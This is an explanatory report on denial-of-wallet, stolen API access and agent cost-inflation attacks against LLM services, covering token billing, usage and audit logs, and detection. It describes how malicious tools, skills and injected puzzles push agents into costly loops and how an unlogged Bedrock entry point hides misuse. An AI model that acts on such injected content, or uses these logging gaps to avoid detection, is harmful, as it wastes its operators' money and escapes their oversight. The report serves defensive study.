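# Denial-of-wallet and agent abuse against LLM APIs, and how usage logs reveal them

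## How LLM services charge, what they record, and how both are abused

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Most businesses that use one send requests to a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or to a cloud company that hosts several providers' models, rather than running a model on their own machines. Their software sends these requests through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program calls another, and the seller charges by the amount of text in the requests and responses.

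Anyone who can make a company's account process more text can therefore spend that company's money. *Denial of wallet* is an attack that harms a victim by running up a metered bill in this way. Other abusers want the model itself, and steal access or get around the rules on its use. All of these abuses leave traces, because a seller who charges by use has to measure that use.

### Tokens and prices

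Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and providers quote prices per million tokens. A bill usually separates a few kinds. Input tokens are everything the model reads in a call, including the developer's standing instructions, any tool descriptions and the user's question. Output tokens are the ones the model writes. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers generally charge for these reasoning tokens at the output rate, even when the user never sees them. Cached input tokens, which the provider processed in an earlier call and can reuse, are charged at a discount.

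Output usually costs several times as much as input because a provider's chips can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generate an answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on those before it, so 500 tokens of output take roughly 500 passes through the model. Providers offset some of this inefficiency by generating answers for many customers at once. They discount cached input because it takes less computation. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can load the stored intermediate results for that text instead of recomputing them. A change near the top of the prompt prevents the provider from reusing the stored results for anything after it.

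The price of a call is then uncached input tokens times the input rate, plus cached input tokens times the cache rate, plus output tokens times the output rate. At invented rates of $3, $0.30 and $15 per million tokens, respectively, a call with 100 uncached input tokens and 10 output tokens costs about a twentieth of a cent. A call with 200,000 uncached input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs 75 cents, more than 1,600 times as much, though each counts as one request.

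### One task through the agent loop

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model calls a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next until the task is done. Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent where a parcel is. The software sends the model the shop's instructions, the list of tools and the question, 2,000 tokens in all. The model answers with a request to look up the order, and the software runs the lookup. The order database returns a 3,000-token record, called the *tool return*.

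The model has no memory between calls, so the next call has to contain the original 2,000 tokens, the model's 100-token request, and the 3,000-token record. In that call the model requests the shipment's status, which returns another 1,000 tokens, and in a third call it writes its answer.

| Call | Input tokens | Of which cached | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: look up the order | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | $0.0075 |
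| 2: check the shipment | 5,100 | 2,000 | 150 | $0.0122 |
| 3: answer the customer | 6,250 | 5,100 | 400 | $0.0110 |
| Whole session | 13,350 | 7,100 | 650 | $0.0306 |

A session here means all the model calls for one task. Without caching, this session would have cost about 5 cents instead of 3. If the model had written 2,000 reasoning tokens before its final answer, they would have added 3 cents and roughly doubled the bill.

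The shop paid for the 3,000-token order record twice, in call 2 and again in call 3, and would have paid for it in every later call. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this re-reading in its account of denial of wallet against agents. It measures the effect with an amplification factor, the session's total input tokens divided by the input tokens of its first call. The parcel query's factor is 13,350 / 2,000, or about 6.7, even without an attacker. The attacker in the paper only needs to control what one already approved tool returns, and needs no password or access to the victim's machines. If the returns are large and the agent keeps making calls, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

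Some agent software rebuilds the conversation before each call, while other software relies on a copy that the provider stores. Zhang and colleagues point out that either design can include old tool returns in later billed input. The newest version of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes each tool request independent of the last, but the agent's software still assembles the conversation, so old tool returns can still be billed again.

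### Keys, identities and who pays

An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each call. The provider charges the account linked to that key. Anyone who has the key can use it, including a stranger who copies it after a developer publishes it by accident.

Cloud companies also use identities. An administrator creates a named user or role and grants it permissions, such as permission to call one particular model. A program proves that it holds the identity with a long-term access key or temporary credentials. A stolen cloud identity can do more damage than a stolen API key, since its permissions may extend well beyond models.

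Either way, the account holder gets the invoice. *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) catalogue of attack techniques, describes an intruder who takes over an identity, sends prompts to models on Amazon Bedrock (AWS's service for hosted models), and resells the access while the account holder owes the charges. The intruder may also request a higher limit on calls per minute. The log records this request as a separate event, which is useful to watch for because a company that hardly uses models has little reason to raise its limits.

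### Three kinds of log

Three kinds of record can describe the same model call. An *audit log* records who called which service, from where, and whether the call succeeded. A *usage record* holds the token counts, the model's name and the cost. A *content log* stores the text of prompts, responses and tool returns. For call 2 of the parcel query, an invented audit entry might contain:

```
time:         2026-11-12 14:03:27 UTC
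identity:     role/support-agent
credential:   access key ending 7Q2F
source IP:    192.0.2.44
client:       Python library
region:       us-west-2
operation:    model call
model:        example-model-1
result:       success
request ID:   req-5512
```

The usage record for the same call:

```
time:            2026-11-12 14:03:27 UTC
request ID:      req-5512
session ID:      parcel-0907
model:           example-model-1
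input tokens:    5,100 (2,000 from cache)
output tokens:   150 (0 reasoning)
cost:            $0.0122
```

And the content log:

```
request ID:      req-5512
request text:    "...order 1182: status shipped, carrier ref 77-410..."
response text:   "look up shipment 77-410"
```

The request ID links them. Real systems divide the fields less neatly, and Bedrock, which AWS documents in detail, is a fair example.

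Amazon Bedrock's audit log is CloudTrail, the service that records actions across an AWS account. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the caller's identity and access key, the time, the IP address, the client software, the model and a request ID, but no prompt text or token counts. When a response is streamed piece by piece, CloudTrail adds another event after the stream ends, with the input and output token totals and the ID of the original request. This event has the same name as the original call, so an analyst who counts events by name will count every streamed call twice.

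AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes Bedrock's content log, called "model invocation logging", which is off by default. When a customer turns it on, each entry holds the full request and response (bodies over 100 KB go into separate storage), the caller's identity and the token counts, so the log also serves as a usage record. The field list published by the log-analysis software company Panther also includes error codes and separate counts for tokens read from the cache and written to it. The AWS format has no field for the agent's task. The only field that callers fill in is an optional set of tags, so a company that wants to add up tokens per session has to put a session ID there from the start.

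AWS's logging has two gaps that matter to defenders. Amazon runs a newer entry point for model calls alongside the older one, and AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail does not record model calls there unless the customer turns this on and pays for it. Detection rules that filter on the older service's name also miss these calls, and invocation logging does not yet cover them. With default settings, someone could therefore run models through the newer entry point, and the customer's security team would have no audit entry or text to examine. The second gap affects agents that reach their tools through Amazon's tool gateway. AWS redacts the contents of requests and responses in the audit entries, so those entries cannot show what a tool sent back.

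Even complete logs need interpretation. AWS's *Creating Custom Dashboards for GenAI Telemetry* offers a query that looks for waste by finding callers who send more than 2,000 input tokens and receive fewer than 200 output tokens. Call 2 of the parcel query, with 5,100 tokens in and 150 out, would match, even though an agent in the middle of a task nearly always reads a lot and writes little.

### Who can see what

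The application's owner, in this case the shop, can record the most detail about its own traffic. Its software assembles every prompt, so the shop can store the text, tag each call with a customer and a session, and keep the token counts returned with each response. It can't record calls that bypass its software, so a thief's use of a copied key appears only in the account's totals.

The cloud customer (often the same company, but a different team) sees every identity in the account, including ones the application never used, along with IP addresses and regions. But all of the shop's customers appear as one caller, the role `support-agent`, and the text is recorded only if somebody turned on the content log beforehand. According to AWS, intruders who start using models in an account that had no applications using them do not commonly turn it on, so stolen use usually leaves no prompts behind.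 Shivam observes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that many companies watch ordinary security events closely but leave AI usage to IT or finance.

A model provider can compare accounts with each other, which no customer can do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), for example, drew on 832 accounts for Anthropic's study of how attackers use AI in cyber operations. But a provider cannot easily tell whether the person using a key has any right to it, and it knows what an agent did on a customer's machines only from the tool returns. Some customers also have agreements that limit how long a provider keeps their text.

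### Four abuses

Who pays and who gains separates the main abuses better than technique does, since the same technique can serve several of them.

| Abuse | Who pays | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating a victim's bill | The victim | Nobody directly; the attacker wants the loss |
| Stealing access (LLMjacking) | The holder of the stolen credential | The thief, and anyone who buys the access |
| Abusing an application's own model | The application's owner | A user or tool operator who gets free work |
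| Breaking a provider's rules with agents or many accounts | Usually the abuser, sometimes at a trial or resale price | The abuser |

The standard name for driving a victim's AI services beyond normal use to raise the cost is *Cost Harvesting*. It is technique AML.T0034 in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, and it has three variants. *Excessive Queries* is a flood of ordinary calls. *Resource-Intensive Queries* is a smaller number of calls with very long inputs, very long outputs or hard reasoning, which MITRE warns may be more difficult to detect and limit. *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers agents that an attacker pushes into needless tool calls or into handing tasks to themselves in a loop. MITRE distinguishes all three from resource hijacking, where adversaries use the victim's computing power for their own purposes.

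LLMjacking is a form of hijacking, and MITRE covers it in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) includes it under "Cloud Service Hijacking" (technique T1496.004) and describes intruders who route requests through proxies to cloud-hosted models, sometimes after switching the service on. A *relay* is a proxy of this kind that pools many accounts or keys and resells access to them.

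In practice the two overlap. The security company CrowdStrike, whose 2026 threat report Shivam summarises, distinguishes them by what the attacker does with the access. It names Cost Harvesting as the most common ATLAS technique in the "Impact" category between July 2025 and June 2026. Motive is a weak basis for such a count because usage logs do not record it. A thief who resells a million calls can run up the same bill as a saboteur who wastes them, so the figure is probably better evidence that victims lose money this way than that attackers intend the loss.

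People can abuse an application's own model without stealing a credential. A member of the public might use a shop's support chatbot as a free general assistant for homework or code. A tool can also exploit an agent. In LeechHijack, a research attack cited by Zhang and colleagues, a tool returns manipulated output that slips unauthorised work into the agent's ordinary task. Every call comes from the expected identity and address, so the audit log looks normal.

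Abusers who break a provider's rules often still pay for their usage. They may open hundreds of accounts and run agents that do what the provider forbids. One form of this abuse is the *distillation campaign*, bulk querying of a model to train another on its answers. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls this "functional model replication" and puts it in the same category as denial of wallet. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community that publishes ranked lists of software risks.) The grouping is useful for engineering because limiting consumption slows both. It can mislead people working on detection, because an alarm meant to catch a customer's unintended spending doesn't help when the spending is deliberate.

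### Jailbreak and prompt injection

MITRE's ATLAS defines *LLM Jailbreak* (AML.T0054) as inducing a model to ignore or override its safety behaviour so that it produces what its makers meant it to withhold. It defines *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051) as feeding a model malicious input that makes it act in unintended ways. The definitions overlap because the *Direct* variant of injection includes a user typing a malicious prompt to get harmful content, which most people would call a jailbreak.

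Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easier to tell apart by who writes the text. In a jailbreak, the user writes it and tries to get the model to break its provider's rules, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional story. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or a tool return, and the instructions redirect the model against its operator or user. For example, an attacker might plant white-on-white text in a web page so that a visiting agent forwards its owner's mail. This sense of prompt injection matches MITRE's *Indirect* variant.

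A defender can tell a jailbreak attempt from a prompt injection by reading the content log, but not the audit log, which doesn't include the text of either. A jailbreak attempt appears in the user's own messages, while an injection arrives in documents or tool returns. Suspending the user is a reasonable response to a jailbreak attempt, but it punishes the victim of an injection.

Either can raise a bill, and MITRE lists prompt injection among the ways to cause Agentic Resource Consumption, but a cost attack does not need prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues stress that a tool return can have the correct format, suit the task and break no content policy, and still be padded so that the agent's owner pays for it repeatedly. A filter that looks for hostile instructions will miss such text because it contains none.

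### Where "denial of wallet" comes from

Attacks that run up metered bills are older than language models. In *Denial of Wallet Preemptive Defence*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett name two earlier forms, click fraud and "Economic Denial of Sustainability", an attack on a cloud customer's running costs. The phrase "denial of wallet" came into use with serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's small programs on demand, adds capacity automatically and charges for each run. A 2019 Help Net Security interview, *Serverless, shadow APIs and Denial of Wallet attacks*, already uses it as the name of a new class of attack.

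*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) formally defined denial of wallet as "forced financial exhaustion". It contrasted this with denial of service, in which a flood of requests overwhelms a server and legitimate visitors cannot get in. When a flood reaches a serverless application, the cloud company adds machines to handle it and the owner pays for them. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the attack as escalating costs without disturbing the service. Because the site stays up, customers do not complain, so the owner misses the usual warning.

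OWASP's 2023–24 list for LLM applications ranked "Model Denial of Service" fourth, according to 0DIN's *Security boundary*. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that the 2025 edition expanded this entry into "Unbounded Consumption", which also covers denial of wallet. OWASP defined the new entry as an application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model) and ranked it tenth of ten. Its recommendations included request limits, timeouts, and logging to spot unusual consumption.

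OWASP (2026) published the current list on 3 August 2026, moving Unbounded Consumption from tenth to sixth (LLM06:2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry's emphasis has moved from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation "through crafted prompts, stolen credentials, or manipulated workflows". That wording brings theft of access and agent attacks under the heading. The entry also treats request limits as insufficient by themselves, and recommends controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop further calls once an agent crosses a limit.

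The higher rank, sixth place, reflects how practitioners rate the risk more than how often anyone loses money to it. OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one quarter to a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Those incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which mostly describe software flaws. Losses from leaked keys are probably scarce in the data because a leaked key involves no software flaw to catalogue.

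## Why an agent's bill can grow faster than its work

The parcel query took three calls, and the shop paid for the largest tool return twice. In a longer task, the model rereads earlier tool returns many more times, so the bill grows faster than the number of actions the agent takes.

Suppose the first prompt is P tokens long, each tool return adds T tokens, and the agent's software keeps everything. Call 1 reads P tokens, call 2 reads P + T, call 3 reads P + 2T, and call N reads P + (N − 1)T. Over the session the agent reads the first prompt N times. It reads the first tool return N − 1 times, the next one N − 2 times, and so on down to the last return, which it reads once. The readings of tool returns add up to N(N − 1)/2, so

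```
total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T
```

Zhang and colleagues use this formula for denial of wallet. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) independently derives the same quadratic growth for any conversation whose software re-sends the full history.

Suppose an agent rereads a prompt of P = 2,000 tokens on every call, along with the T = 1,000 tokens that each earlier call added to its context. Ten calls read 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens. Fifty calls read 100,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,325,000, so five times the calls use about twenty times the input tokens. At $3 per million input tokens, the input costs about 20 cents for the short session and $3.98 for the long one. Output grows in proportion to the number of calls. At 100 tokens per call and $15 per million, it adds 1.5 cents to the short session and 7.5 cents to the long one.

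The formula fits at least one real agent well. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), a test in which agents explore images to work out where they are, the median prompt for Google's Gemini 3 Flash grew from about 1,100 tokens at step 1 to 32,600 at step 40. Those two numbers imply returns of about 800 tokens per step and a forty-step total of 674,000, close to the 649,000 that the median episode used.

The formula also holds when the provider stores the conversation: OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens in a chain of responses.

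Other sessions grow less smoothly. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports that the median prompt of a research agent in production grew from 9,764 tokens at call 1 to 68,118 at call 30. But in 90.9% of research sessions with more than one call, the prompt shrank at least once, and the median cut left less than a quarter of the text. A plausible cause is software that shortens the history as it nears the model's size limit. The formula best describes growth between these cuts.

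### What cached-input discounts change

Agents are well suited to caching because each prompt begins with a copy of the previous one, but storing text costs extra. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists five-minute cache writes at 1.25 times the input rate and reads at a tenth of it on most models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that means $3 per million tokens for ordinary input, $3.75 for writes and $0.30 for reads.

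In the ideal case, the provider charges the write price for each token once and the read price every time after that. The fifty-call session then writes 51,000 tokens and reads 1,274,000 from the cache, so its input costs 57 cents instead of $3.98. The ten-call session costs just under 6 cents. Five times as many calls now cost ten times as much, down from twenty times, but the quadratic part of the cost remains, at a tenth of its former price. A 200-call session costs $6.78, about twelve times as much as the fifty-call session.

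After about 25 calls in this example, re-reading costs more than first-time processing. This happens after about 50 calls on Claude Opus 5.5, where reads cost a twentieth of the input rate, and after about 100 on Claude Fable 5.2, where they cost a fortieth.

exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* gives the same picture from practice. The company, which develops a coding agent, broke down the cost of an unremarkable session that came to $12.93. Cache reads were half of the cost by the time the prompt reached 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end. Its sample of 250 other conversations showed wide variation, because the cost of reads depends on the number of tokens times the number of calls, and some agents reach the same prompt length in far fewer calls than others.

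The discount also lapses when the cache entry expires, which by default on Anthropic's API happens five minutes after its last use. If the user pauses for longer than that before call 50 of the example, the provider has to process all 51,000 tokens again at the write price, and the call costs 19 cents instead of 2. Savings also vary by provider. Zhang and colleagues found that caching halved the cost of their test sessions on Mistral, where 58% of input came from the cache, but saved under 1% on Groq, where 2% of input did.

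### What shorter histories change

If the software holds the prompt to a fixed size, total input grows only in proportion to the number of calls. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that when an agent summarised its own progress after each action, its prompt levelled off near 12,600 tokens, compared with more than 43,000 after 15 actions when it kept the full history.

Sending fewer tokens doesn't always reduce the bill, however, because editing the history invalidates the cache. The table shows the input cost of the fifty-call session under four policies. In the third, the software drops the oldest returns before every call to hold the prompt to 10,000 tokens. In the fourth, it makes one extra call after call 25 to replace the history with a 1,000-token summary.

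| Treatment of the history | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, no caching | 1,325,000 | $3.98 |
| Keep everything, ideal caching | 1,325,000 | $0.57 |
| Drop the oldest returns before every call, with caching | 464,000 | $1.06 |
| Summarise once, with caching | 752,000 | $0.42 |

An agent that constantly trims its context reads about a third as many tokens as one that keeps everything in the cache, but costs nearly twice as much. Each deletion changes the text just after the first prompt, so the provider can reuse only that prompt's 2,000 tokens from the cache. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns about this and describes a setting for the minimum amount to clear at a time, so that the saving justifies the new cache write.

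Shortening an agent's history can also break its task. Zhang and colleagues ran sets of 12 tasks on two providers, and either kept all tool returns, deleted the older ones, or had fixed code replace the older ones with short summaries of the facts. When the returns were mostly repetitive, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. When later steps needed earlier records, agents whose older returns were deleted finished 2 of 12 tasks on each provider, while those with summaries finished 10 and 11. These sessions were tiny (the typical difference in cost was about a hundredth of a cent), so the percentages are weak evidence about long ones.

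### Five levers and the fields they move

Anyone who raises the bill, deliberately or by accident, does so by changing at least one quantity in the arithmetic above. Each change affects a particular part of the usage record.

| Lever | Where it appears in the usage records |
|---|---|
| Larger retained input | Cache-write or uncached input tokens on the call where the text arrives, then cached input tokens on every later call |
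| Longer output or reasoning | Output tokens and reasoning tokens |
| More calls | Number of records with the same session ID |
| Dearer model | Model name, and cost per token |
| More sessions | Number of session IDs per key or user |

The timing of a large tool return matters as much as its size. If the first call in a fifty-call session returns 10,000 tokens, the agent reads them on each of the 49 later calls, for a total of 490,000 tokens. If the same return arrives after call 40, the agent reads it only ten times, or 100,000 tokens.

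Reasoning can be billed as output when the model writes it and again as input when the model rereads it, which Anthropic's newer models do by default because they keep earlier reasoning in the conversation. The cached fifty-call session cost $0.57 without reasoning. If the model writes 2,000 reasoning tokens per call, writing them adds $1.50 and rereading them adds another $1.07.

The choice of model can affect the bill more than anything else. In OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much per input token as GPT-6 Luna ($10 versus $0.10 per million). A thief with a copied key can usually pick the model, while a hostile tool is limited to the model the victim's agent already runs. Long prompts can also raise a model's price per token. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens is charged double the usual rate for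 all its input and 1.5 times the usual rate for all its output. Claude Haiku 5.5's input price rises fivefold when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached text.

Providers use the same field name for different quantities. In Anthropic's usage records, `input_tokens` excludes tokens read from or written to the cache. A call with 100,000 cached tokens and 50 new ones has `input_tokens: 50`, so an analyst has to add `cache_read_input_tokens` and `cache_creation_input_tokens` to get the full prompt size. In the sample record in xAI's *Prompt Caching*, `input_tokens` is 125, which includes the 98 cached tokens. A rule written for one format would undercount or double-count tokens in the other.

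### The amplification factor

When tool returns are all the same size, the amplification factor (total input over first-call input) is N + N(N − 1)/2 · T/P, or 32.5 for the ten-call session and 662.5 for the fifty-call one. The factor reflects re-reading, and it doesn't depend on prices, so it can be compared across models.

Its weakness is the P in the denominator. The table keeps ten calls and 1,000-token returns, and changes only the first prompt.

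| First prompt | Total input | Amplification factor | Input cost, uncached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 46,000 | 460 | $0.14 |
| 2,000 tokens | 65,000 | 32.5 | $0.20 |
| 20,000 tokens | 245,000 | 12.3 | $0.74 |

Ranking these sessions by the factor puts them in exactly the wrong order by cost. The highest factor that Zhang and colleagues measured was 14,293, but the most expensive attack session they could price cost $3.40.

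*TokenCast* (2026), a study of forecasting token use, describes an agent that answered a question about some long documents in its first call, with a prompt of about 130,000 tokens, but could not save the answer because the file already existed. It made five more calls to deal with this, and each processed the documents again. The session used 785,146 input tokens, for an amplification factor of 6. Without caching, those tokens would cost $2.36 at $3 per million.

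A high ratio is also normal for some work. *Pull* (2026) examined 287 coding-assistant sessions and found 5.56 billion billed tokens for 280 million tokens of original content, about 20 to 1. That ratio isn't comparable with the amplification factor, because it divides by all the distinct text and the factor divides by the first call. The factor also misses some expensive sessions. A single call that writes 100,000 reasoning tokens has a factor of 1, as does each of a thousand one-call sessions. A report of amplification therefore needs to include the dollar cost, and preferably the size of the first prompt.

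### Growth between calls

The difference between one call's total input and the previous call's is roughly what the agent has just added to its history. In the example, this difference stays at 1,000 tokens per call even as the total grows past a million, so it is a better early signal than the total.

Suppose a tool in that session behaves normally for five calls, then starts returning 10,000 tokens each time. The growth figure jumps tenfold at call 7, the first call to include a padded return. The session total at that point is 44,000 tokens, only a quarter above the usual 35,000. A token limit high enough to let the ordinary fifty-call session finish would not trip until call 21, after the agent had read 1.33 million tokens.

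The growth figure can miss abuse and flag ordinary work. Long answers, a more expensive model and extra sessions can all raise the bill without changing it, and a steady loop of small tool returns keeps it low while N drives up the bill. Ordinary work can also make it jump, as when an agent opens a large file and adds it all to the context at once. *TokTier* (2026) found that the median step in one set of agent traces added 857 tokens to 126,180 already in the cache, but that some calls process their entire context afresh when a session starts or the software rebuilds the context. A rebuild sharply raises the cache-write count even though the prompt has barely grown, so a rule based on new tokens would mistake it for a huge tool return. Comparing total input instead avoids this mistake.

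Shortening the history also complicates the comparison. After a summary, the prompt may shrink by three-quarters and then grow quickly again, so measured growth is negative for one call and the session total doesn't show the reset. Tests on recorded sessions are needed to determine whether a growth threshold can separate attacks from this kind of traffic.

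## Laboratory attacks that inflate the cost of models and agents

The factors described in the previous section raise a bill no matter who causes them. Since early 2025, security researchers have been testing whether an outsider can cause them on purpose. The attackers in their experiments have little access and don't hold the victim's password or key. Some only type prompts, while others edit a web page that a model will read or operate a tool that an agent already uses.

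### Long answers and long reasoning

The most direct attack makes the model's answer longer, because output costs several times as much as input and a short prompt can produce a very long reply. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang et al., 2025; NDSS security conference, February 2026) describes a search for 20-token prompts that make a model write until it reaches its output limit. The attacker is an ordinary API customer who sees only the returned text. A program sends a prompt, measures the reply, and uses its length to choose the next prompt. The team tested this on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2, with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. The search succeeded within a budget of 10,000 tokens on four models and within 100,000 on the others. It cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents on an OpenAI model.

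An attacker who uses their own API key pays for the long answers. The loss falls on someone else only if the attacker goes through a public chatbot, a free tier or a stolen key. Even then, 4,096 output tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about 4 cents, so the attacker needs a great many calls to cause a large loss.

ThinkTrap is mainly a denial-of-service study. The researchers ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards, sent it ten of their attack prompts a minute, and allowed up to 32,768 output tokens per reply. After about 80 prompts the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. Lowering the limit to 1,024 made almost no difference, and only a limit of 128 kept the server steady. The result is more relevant to a company that hosts its own model than to Google or OpenAI, which have far more hardware. In usage records, the attack would appear as calls with about 20 input tokens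 and an output count at the limit.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds cost to an account someone else already pays for. The attacker edits a web page, document or code file that the victim's application will fetch, adding a puzzle unrelated to the user's question and a pretext for solving it. A reasoning model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question as usual. Difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how many tokens a puzzle will use. Across three models, Sudoku puzzles used about 21,000 reasoning tokens on average, and olympiad mathematics problems used about 9,000. The researchers suspect that models spend longest on problems with many small steps they can check, because each check can lead them to go back and try again.

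The tests covered nine models answering questions from supplied text. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions with web articles attached, the puzzle multiplied reasoning tokens by 3 to 13, depending on the model, with OpenAI's o1 at the top of that range. On SQuAD, where the passages are short, o1's multiple was 46. The puzzle added roughly 7,000 reasoning tokens in both cases, but the multiple was larger on SQuAD because o1 used fewer reasoning tokens there without the puzzle. Accuracy changed little, rising from 91% to 95% on FreshQA and staying at 100% on SQuAD.

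A user who reads the answer therefore sees nothing wrong, but the usage record changes a lot. For o1, input grew by about 330 tokens and reasoning by thousands, while the visible answer stayed about the same length. A simple token count would have detected the attack better than content filters did. The researchers ran the poisoned text through Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, which screen prompts for attacks, and none flagged it, because a puzzle contains none of the usual signs of a jailbreak.

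An OverThink attacker does not need access to the victim's model. Puzzles tuned on o1 multiplied DeepSeek R1's reasoning by 12, slightly more than puzzles tuned on R1 itself. ThinkTrap's prompts transferred poorly even between related models, so its attacker has to query the target repeatedly. Kumar and colleagues point out that repeated querying is slow and leaves a pattern the target's operator can detect.

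### Tools that keep an agent busy

A model can write only up to its output limit in a single call, but an agent makes many calls. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, took ordinary tool servers and changed only the text that agents read. The altered tool withholds its result until the agent has made a series of follow-up calls, each with a long, useless argument that the model must write. It then returns the real result. The attacker controls only the tool server.

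The team ran six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, on 464 queries from two tool-use benchmarks. Under attack, average output rose to between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query. The paper's best-known figure, a 658-fold increase in "per-query cost", covers only Mistral Large's output tokens, not input tokens or prices. Seed-32B had the smallest increase, 66-fold, because it normally produces more output. Under attack it produced about 85,000 tokens per query, far more than Mistral Large.

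In 76% to 96% of queries, the agent took the long detour and still answered correctly. With benign tools, it had answered 84% to 100% correctly. Safety models that read the whole interaction flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Caps on tokens or tool calls limited the loss, but the attack used up most of the remaining allowance. The logs offer a better clue. Agents usually read a lot and write little, but under this attack they write thousands of tokens in calls that end with another request to the same tool.

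Zhou and colleagues ran all of this in a simulator with canned tool results. Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a similar attack on a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Users extend OpenClaw with *skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts, often written by strangers. The malicious skill requires a multi-stage "verification" before it releases a correct result, and the attacker's main task is to get it installed. OpenClaw also gives its model a command line, and the models used it to run short scripts that generated the long text for each stage instead of writing it out themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote more than 1,273 output tokens per request, whereas Zhou and colleagues' models had written tens of thousands.

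The cost still rose because each stage added calls and each call included the history again. Input grew by 2.7 to 2.9 times on DeepSeek V4 Flash, 3.8 to 5.1 times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.3 to 16.4 times on Gemini. An earlier version of the study, cited by Zhang and colleagues, reported 6 to 7 times. At list prices, Gemini's cost per request went from 2 cents to as much as 29 cents. Claude's went from 19 cents to $1.01 in a run that never returned the result.

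These dollar figures are upper bounds because they ignore cache discounts, and more than 90% of the input in the most aggressive runs came from the cache. The multiples also compare attacks with typical requests. When Dong and Lu paired one Gemini attack with a matching normal run, the multiple was 8.9. That attack made nine extra model calls and six extra tool calls, and took 56 seconds longer. Someone watching a chat window might notice, but a scheduled job displays nothing while it runs, so only the logs and usage records would reveal the attack.

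In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) inflated token use without long arguments. They wrote 14 simple tools whose descriptions and results direct the agent to another tool for one more check or revision, until the chain returns to its start. Each call looks reasonable by itself. They added these tools to 44 normal ones in Qwen Code, a coding agent, and ran five models on seven programming problems that all of them could normally solve. Average token use rose by 5.5 times (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 142 times (MiniMax-M2).

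These numbers depend heavily on the limits set in the experiment. Lee and colleagues allowed 1,000 turns per session, and still had to kill some runs that used up their budget without producing output. A company that stops its agents after 50 calls would not see multiples this large from a single session.

They also gave a general-purpose agent 100 random tools per question, with and without the 14 malicious ones. The malicious tools multiplied token use by up to 14.6. On a set of hard science questions, they multiplied it by 2.5 to 10.8, while accuracy barely changed for most models. On a coding test, three models fell below 10% accuracy, so the failures would reveal the attack. Token use often rose as much or more when normal tools were present. For GLM-4.7 on the science questions, the malicious tools multiplied token use by 6.1 alone and by 10.8 when mixed with normal tools. The researchers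 suspect that normal calls break up the repetition. If so, a rule that looks for identical calls in a row would miss many loops, and counting how often a session returns to the same tool would work better.

Prompt injection can cause loops too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, cites earlier work in which injected instructions trapped agents in endless loops more than 80% of the time.

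Ranking these studies by their headline multiples is misleading because each counts something different. The table prices the extra tokens in each study at the same illustrative rates as before, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Experiment | What the multiple counts | Normal | Under attack | Multiple | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, o1 on SQuAD | Reasoning tokens per answer | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | $0.11 |
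| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral Large | Output tokens per query | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | $0.86 |
| Dong and Lu, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Input tokens per request | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16 | $0.62 |
| Lee and colleagues, MiniMax-M2 | All tokens per problem | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142 | $19 |
| Lee and colleagues, GLM-4.6 | All tokens per problem | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101 | $100 |

The last two rows are calculated as if every token were uncached input. With perfect caching, the last three figures would fall to about a tenth. The loops would still cost the most. A long loop on a model that was already using many tokens costs far more than the 658-fold attack.

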